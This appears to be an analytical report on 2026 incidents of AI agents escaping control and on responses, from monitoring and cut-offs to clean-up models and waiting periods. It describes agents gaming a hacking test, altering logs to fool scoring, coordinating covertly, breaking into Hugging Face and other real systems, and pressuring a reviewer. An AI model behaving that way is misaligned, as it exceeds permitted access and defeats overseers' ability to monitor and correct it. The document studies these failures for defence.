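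Most of these agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI later checked the records of a training run that had contributed to this model and found that unauthorised communication had become more common as training went on. Removing the messages during the clean-up couldn't undo what the model had learned.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided the work among themselves, and one agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments during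 its active periods.

The agents were trying to pass a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

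Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator-level control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Some agents refused to take part after reading the board, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data. Activity dropped sharply by the end of 13 July, after many of the agents' test runs had ended. METR couldn't establish why so many ended at the same time.

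Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems started an investigation, which linked that activity to the break-in a day later. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI apparently hadn't known its agents had attacked another company until Hugging Face came forward.

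By then the first note on the board was ten weeks old. Staff had seen the board after two weeks and again in June, so the delay came mostly because they failed to recognise how serious it was. Removal also took time. Responders disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Teams reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the models involved, but on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use. OpenAI controlled all these machines, whereas the same clean-up on rented or hijacked machines would have needed the help of many owners.

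Several critics blame the incident on carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said that basic engineering could have prevented it, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports that security researchers found the attack conspicuous and its techniques old. In *The first known runaway AI agent*, Alderson sees the incident as a familiar case of people trusting a tool that was less secure than they thought.

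OpenAI's findings support much of this criticism. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The model was also over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Even so, the critics' explanation isn't very reassuring about how much time there would be. OpenAI had tested the closed-off computers, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. One of the best-funded AI companies neglected basic precautions for ten weeks, and a system with worse aims could benefit from the same neglect.

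The incident is imperfect evidence about rogue AI, because OpenAI could have switched the agents off on any day. The agents were trying to get high test scores, and mostly made little effort to avoid human attention. They did look for ways to alter the records of their own actions to fool the scoring program, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. A system seriously trying to hide from people would probably have lasted longer.

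### How long other incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

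In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it withdrew that reading in September because the models had explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. One of its new monitoring tools would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's claim that the target was simulated. An AI monitor can therefore make the same mistake as the system it monitors, which is another reason not to treat each month's check as an independent chance of detection.

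The records had been available for months. Anthropic searched them because another company had disclosed a problem. The chance of discovery had been close to zero in June, but within two days it became close to certain. This is good evidence that failures warn people, even when they happen elsewhere.

The warning did not have the same effect everywhere, though. On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute began to act against real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the internet open and switched off some of the models' safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its reviewer, who refused. On 28 July the institute's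 general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Such access is no longer standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. They warn that the invalid reasons models give for their actions could make monitoring harder.

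In another case, which came to light in September, OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of this (Fortune, 2026). Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier. If so, OpenAI's discovery did not warn anyone else.

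| Incident | First known activity | Discovery | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's message board | 12 May | Seen in late May, understood around 20 July | 2 weeks, then 10 weeks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Announced by Hugging Face on 16 July, traced to OpenAI on 20 July | Up to 5 days, then 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
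| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | About 7 months |
| UK AISI test | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| German wiki | By 26 May | Public in early September | Over 3 months for the public |

These delays are shorter than the ten months that discovery would take on average at a steady 10 percent chance a month. But the table leaves out operations that nobody has found yet, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. The incidents also took place in tests that kept detailed records, and a rogue AI on rented machines wouldn't supply such records to anyone. On the other hand, most of the tests had no monitoring designed to catch this behaviour, and the companies have since added it.

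The incidents suggest that rival AI systems may not keep each other in check. More than half of the agents on OpenAI's second board joined the attack, and in the UK test one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. These agents had similar goals, and those on OpenAI's board came from one company, so a competitor's model might behave differently. AI monitors did better in OpenAI's retrospective tests, flagging many of the dangerous actions.

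People did react to the warnings. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. Senator Bernie Sanders called on three AI companies to stop development. On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. That is quick for a legislature but far too slow for a system that can take over a company's servers in 13 hours, so a warning helps lawmakers only if the next serious attempt is months away.

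None of these groups of agents set up a lasting operation outside the machines where the tests ran. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but couldn't make them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

### Looking for signs in public

All the detection described so far relied on companies and institutes observing their own systems, and they may be slow to tell anyone else what they find. Bollinger and her co-authors propose that independent groups look for signs of loss of control in public evidence, using methods that investigators already apply to weapons programmes and cybercrime. They want an international monitoring body that doesn't depend on AI companies for money.

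They list 12 kinds of observable trace and rate each on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal. User-published conversations in which a system behaves deceptively or ignores instructions score high on both. So do signs that an agent has done far more than its task required, or has applied great skill to a trivial goal. Unexpected connections or copying between servers would reveal a lot, but outsiders can rarely see this activity unless a regulator gives them access.

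The specialists had most confidence in watching requests to the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. This would suit text-file agents, because an agent that relies on such a model has to contact one of these companies at every step. A system that runs its own weights on rented or hijacked chips makes no such requests. The signal is also only partly public, because the cloud companies would have to share data that they now keep private.

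Bollinger and colleagues say that public evidence alone isn't enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that they haven't tested their methods on real incidents. When they published in June, they knew of no confirmed case, although agents were already using the German wiki.

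## What can be done in months that cannot be done in hours

A response that takes a week to organise can't stop a takeover that finishes in a day, though it may work well against one that takes a year. The harm from a delay depends on how much the rogue population grows in the meantime. The table shows this for three growth rates from earlier sections.

| Growth rate | Growth in 1 hour | In 1 day | In 1 week | In 1 month |
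| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 4 hours | 19% | 64-fold | Fills every suitable machine | Fills every suitable machine |
| Doubles every 3 days | 1% | 26% | 5-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 39% a month | 0.05% | 1% | 8% | 39% |

If copies fund themselves from their earnings and their number grows by 39 percent a month, people can spend a week discussing what to do and lose little. But if the number doubles every four hours, 100 copies become 6,400 after one day's delay and about 410,000 after two.

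### Removal against replication

As with a worm, the population shrinks if defenders remove copies faster than the system makes them. While suitable machines are plentiful, the earlier equation for worm spread with repairs simplifies to

dN/dt = (b − d) · N

N(t) is the number of copies after t months. The replication rate b is the number of copies made each month per existing copy, and the removal rate d is the number shut down each month per existing copy. If both rates stay constant, N(t) = N(0) · e^((b − d)t).

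If nobody removes any copies, a replication rate of 0.33 a month gives the 39 percent monthly growth of the self-funding example. If defenders then reach a removal rate of 0.53, which is 60 percent higher than the replication rate, the average copy lasts a little under two months and the population shrinks at a net rate of 0.20 a month. A million copies would take ln(1,000,000) / 0.20 = 69 months, or almost six years, to shrink to one.

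| Situation | b | d | From a million copies to one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 0.33 | 0.53 | 69 months |
| Defenders prevent all new copies | 0 | 0.53 | 26 months |
| Defenders remove copies twice as fast | 0.33 | 1.06 | 19 months |
| Both | 0 | 1.06 | 13 months |
| Removal barely exceeds replication | 0.33 | 0.35 | 58 years |

The equation optimistically assumes that the clean-up effort grows with the population. At 33% growth a month, a team that can remove only 1,000 copies a month will shrink a population of 2,000, which adds 660 a month, but not one of 5,000, which adds 1,650. The threshold is 1,000 / 0.33, or about 3,000 copies. The best argument for acting early, even when growth is slow, is that the team can't shrink the population once it passes this threshold.

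### The first hours

Within hours, only measures prepared beforehand can work. One is an automatic cut-off, which suspends an agent's accounts and network access as soon as monitoring software detects suspicious activity. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers plan how to restrict agents in this way and, if necessary, shut them down. A cut-off can stop every copy of the system in minutes, but only while all the copies and their weights are still on the developer's machines.

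Automatic cut-offs are difficult to use because of false alarms. If a company starts 10,000 agent runs a day and its cut-off wrongly stops one in a thousand, engineers will lose ten runs a day. With one real emergency a year, they would see 3,650 false alarms for each true one and would probably start overriding the system. A human reviewer, on the other hand, may let a real problem continue. During OpenAI's incident, on-call staff looked at a real alert in June and advised that the test could go on.

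Isolating targets from the internet protects them and limits deaths, though it hardly affects the AI system's growth. A water company that can disconnect and work its pumps by hand will keep supplying water whatever happens on its network. This only works where manual controls still exist and enough staff know how to use them.

Someone also needs standing authority to order a shutdown without first calling a meeting. The UK AI Security Institute had this authority over its own tests, and stopped them all within an hour of noticing unusual traffic. No single body would have that authority over copies of an AI system running on rented machines in six countries.

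### Emergency measures with global reach

Governments might consider more drastic measures if copies were already running all over the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

The first is an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the Earth that can destroy electronics on the ground. But the strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Buildings also weaken the pulse: metal walls without windows cut it tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid would probably suffer more than the chips. Other nuclear powers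 might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. The United States might try to make the largest network operators stop carrying traffic, but many of them are abroad. The country has more influence over the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run them are American. But stored address records would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, though private cables and satellites would still carry some.

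Even a perfect shutdown would only reduce b to zero. Clearing a million copies would then take 26 months at a removal rate of 0.53. No country could do without payments, hospital systems and traffic control for that long. Defenders also need the internet to find copies and contact the owners of machines, so a shutdown would probably lower d as well.

The third option is to use AI against AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would find its copies and delete them. Hunters might have an advantage because they could run in well-supplied data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather machines wherever it could. Vermeer considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. Restrictions that kept a hunter under control might make it too weak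 to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and advance planning with other countries matter more. The study deliberately considers an extreme case, in which the AI has spread worldwide and can survive without human maintainers. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre. These would be much more useful against a system that needs racks of expensive chips, because it could run in far fewer places.

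### Finding out who is responsible

Most other responses require cooperation between countries, and governments would first want to know who was attacking them. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) studied the decision about how to respond by running a two-hour role-playing exercise four times from spring 2025, with different people each time. The 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the senior US officials who advise the president in a crisis.

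In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

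Participants' choices depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and ask for its help at the same time, so blaming the wrong attacker in the first week could prevent it from responding correctly a week later.

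Some measures made sense regardless of who was responsible. Participants wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they thought the government had little ability to do this selectively. In the second half, every group wanted to counterattack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy machines.

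The exercise is evidence about what officials would ask for, but not about what would work. The organisers also made the officials' task easier by supplying a firm answer after a week. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in took only four days from the public announcement, but OpenAI had detailed records of its own agents. The makers of the Conficker worm left no such records, and iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures* reports that the failure to identify them was a major weakness of the campaign against the worm.

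Participants in all four groups also wanted a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. Amodei credits the White House with taking steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could save days if each side believes what the other tells it.

### Closing accounts and fixing flaws

Companies can act while governments argue about responsibility. Cloud providers can close accounts, model providers can refuse requests, and currency exchanges can freeze funds. These steps take days once a company knows what to look for. They would most affect text-file agents, which can't run without someone else's model, and would not affect copies on hijacked machines.

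A single round of closures would reduce the number of copies only temporarily. If cloud companies shut down 80 percent of a million copies in one week, and the remaining 200,000 kept growing at 39 percent a month, there would be a million again in about five months. To prevent this, companies would also have to check new customers more carefully, which would lower the replication rate.

Emergency fixes for software flaws also lower the replication rate, but only as fast as people install them. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw that Conficker used about a month before the worm appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study of the campaign against the worm, reports an estimate by the security firm Qualys that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, more than two months after its release. If a system depends on one flaw and 30 percent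 of its targets remain vulnerable, its replication rate falls to 30 percent of what it was. A population that had doubled every three days would then double every ten, which helps greatly, but at the original rate it would have doubled 20 times in the two months before the fix had spread that far.

An AI system that chooses among many flaws would lose much less. If it used five equally good ones, fixing one on 70 percent of machines would reduce its replication rate by about 14 percent.

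AI also helps owners find flaws in their own systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, partly by delaying its next model and moving staff to security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them. The total suggests that even a company that expects skilled attackers has much to repair, though it doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain.

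### What happened to Conficker

The campaign against the Conficker worm is the best historical example of a clean-up lasting months or years. Each day, infected computers checked a new list of internet addresses, initially 250, for instructions. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which tried to register or block each address before the worm's makers could use it.

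The makers adapted by releasing a version in February 2009 that would choose from 50,000 addresses a day, starting on 1 April. Nearly a million computers received it despite the group's efforts. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocks with more than 100 countries. Its success was impressive, although SecurityWeek notes that local laws sometimes hindered the work. ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates the internet's address system, describes a containment effort of nearly a year.

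Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had kept the worm's makers from controlling the botnet. All 15 interviewees were members of the working group, so they had some interest in thinking so, but they openly admitted that they had failed to clean the infected machines. Millions of machines still carried the worm in 2010. Years later, researchers still saw infected machines connecting from more than a million IP addresses, according to CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*.

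Remnants of an infection last because the machines that are easy to clean are cleaned first, leaving those whose owners don't know about the infection, can't fix it or don't care. Computers with counterfeit copies of Windows couldn't get Microsoft's fix for the flaw that Conficker exploited. Some infected systems still lacked the fix after nearly four years. Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle, quoted in Dark Reading, thought the technical staff probably didn't know those machines were on their networks. Even installing the fix wasn't enough, because Conficker also got in through weak or stolen passwords.

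The simple equation misses this because it uses one removal rate for every machine. For example, a million copies might have a replication rate of 0.33, with nine in ten on maintained machines, where the removal rate is 0.53, and the rest on neglected machines, where it is 0.05. The average removal rate is 0.48, which is higher than the replication rate, so the clean-up seems to be working. If each group of copies spreads only to machines of its own kind, the total falls to about 710,000 after four months. But the copies on neglected machines have been multiplying all along, so the total then rises and passes a million again in the eighth month.

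Real clean-ups can be far slower than a net decline of 0.20 a month. The Conficker worm may have gone from 5 million machines to 1 million in six years, though this is a rough guess. That would be a net decline of about 0.02 a month. Some countries did better than others. CIO reports that Finland's special effort helped, but that Norway and Sweden kept the worm under control without one.

Unlike Conficker, a large rogue AI model can't hide for years on a forgotten office computer, because it needs expensive chips whose owners watch them. Small models and ordinary hijacked devices could persist as Conficker did. The group's main success was cutting the worm off from its makers. That would also work against a botnet controlled by a model elsewhere, but a copy of the model with its own weights can decide for itself what to do next.

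### Chips, laws and treaties

Governments can restrict who buys AI chips and require cloud companies to know what their customers are running. These rules mainly lower the maximum number of AI copies that can run at once, and they don't affect models that run on household devices.

Legislation takes months even when few people object. The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent testing of the most capable models on 24 July 2026, as part of a larger bill. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the Senate and House were still negotiating the bill in early December. It will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

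RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a study in early 2025 that asked 24 US specialists to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. They had limited optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical as the rounds went on. The incidents of 2026 have since made politicians more interested in such measures, so the specialists' doubts about feasibility may be out of date. But a law passed after a takeover has begun would still help only if the takeover lasted a year or more.

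### Before anything escapes

All these responses work better if the system never leaves its developer. Clymer, who wrote the takeover story discussed earlier, and his co-authors held a two-day workshop for 20 specialists, including researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories. The group agreed on two thresholds and on safeguards developers should have in place before crossing each.

A company crosses the first threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its software research more than laying off half its researchers and engineers would. By then it should thoroughly understand how its models are trained and tested, even if AI does most of that work. It should also be able to detect agents that use large amounts of compute without permission.

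The second threshold comes when AI agents could quickly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little human help and less than 100 times the compute leading developers use for training. By then, a developer should promptly tell its government about new catastrophic risks, and its security should stop both spies and its own AI systems from taking the weights. Clymer and colleagues worry that an escaped system might be like a "ticking time bomb", becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself.

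Anthropic may already have crossed the first threshold. In its March survey, the typical researcher estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. If that were right, losing AI would cut output by three-quarters, while losing half the staff should cut it by half at most. Even a true figure of a little over two would be enough to cross the threshold. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and more output per person doesn't necessarily mean faster research, so the survey isn't conclusive. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so if the threshold has been crossed, many of them would be late.

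Amodei's proposals address the same period. In September he committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside specialists with nearly the same access as employees, who report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. OpenAI took weeks to understand its agents' message board, and an evaluator on site could shorten a delay like that. Evaluators can't help much if nobody has to act on their warnings, so the November plan would also let government or licensed outside testers block a release or a training run.

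The plan's other main element is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company couldn't use it to improve later models. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for safety and security work. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He calculates that if an AI that nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each adds only 84 days. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, even if nobody else does. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

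Häggström's calculation can be extended to longer waits and different speeds of research. The table assumes that no progress happens during a wait.

| Wait after each model | Six generations of 24 hours each | Six generations of 3 months each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 days | 18 months |
| 14 days | 3 months | 21 months |
| 60 days | 12 months | 30 months |
| 90 days | 18 months | 36 months |

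A waiting period makes the biggest difference if self-improvement is very fast. Even a 14-day wait would stretch six days of self-improvement to three months, but it would hardly matter at today's pace. Häggström's objection is therefore strongest if progress stays slow enough for people to follow without a waiting period. Fourteen days is still short for testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

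A company could continue its research with other models during the wait, so the assumption that nothing happens in that time is doubtful. On 8 December a Californian senator introduced a bill that includes a waiting period and a cap on the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support it and have advised one of its sponsors, but they point out that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. A small new model using the latest methods might be better at research than the older, larger models that the wait allows. They also fear that the bill would come too late, because their median forecasts for an AI that outperforms human researchers fall in 2027. The bill's limits would begin in April 2027, and independent checks on companies' compute figures only in October 2028.

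David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to an earlier testing proposal by Amodei. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which wouldn't accept the same limits (Fortune, August 2026). The magazine's writer replied that San Francisco's restaurants are heavily regulated and still compete. That reply addresses competition at home better than competition with China. If a Chinese developer reached dangerous self-improvement first, an American waiting period would have achieved little.

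### Measures for either speed

Some measures help whether a takeover lasts hours or years, while others are useful only if it is slow.

| Measure | If the takeover lasts hours | If it lasts months or years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security that keeps weights from leaving | Prevents escape | Prevents escape, until open models are as dangerous |
| Automatic cut-offs | Work while all copies are inside | The same |
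| Manual controls for water, power and hospitals | Reduce deaths from disruption | Also allow time for repairs |
| Waiting periods for developers | Slow the approach to danger, but do nothing after an escape | The same, with a smaller effect |
| Closing accounts and fixing flaws | Mostly too late | Slow the growth, if people keep at it |
| Clean-up, chip rules and treaties | Useful only if already in force | Could reverse the growth |

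The measures that work within hours take the longest to prepare. Strong security for model weights may take years to build, and a hospital can't install manual controls during an attack. A long period before an AI escapes is therefore valuable even if the takeover itself is fast.

If growth is slow, a security team that finds one copy should usually watch it for a while and look for the others, because a partial clean-up leaves the best-hidden copies behind. The team should cut off whatever it can see if growth is fast. Over a week of watching, the number of copies rises by 8 percent at the slowest rate in the first table and multiplies by five at the middle rate. At the fastest rate, copies fill every suitable machine. The team could start by counting the copies it can find, then counting again a few hours later, since even a rough growth rate would help it decide whether to wait.
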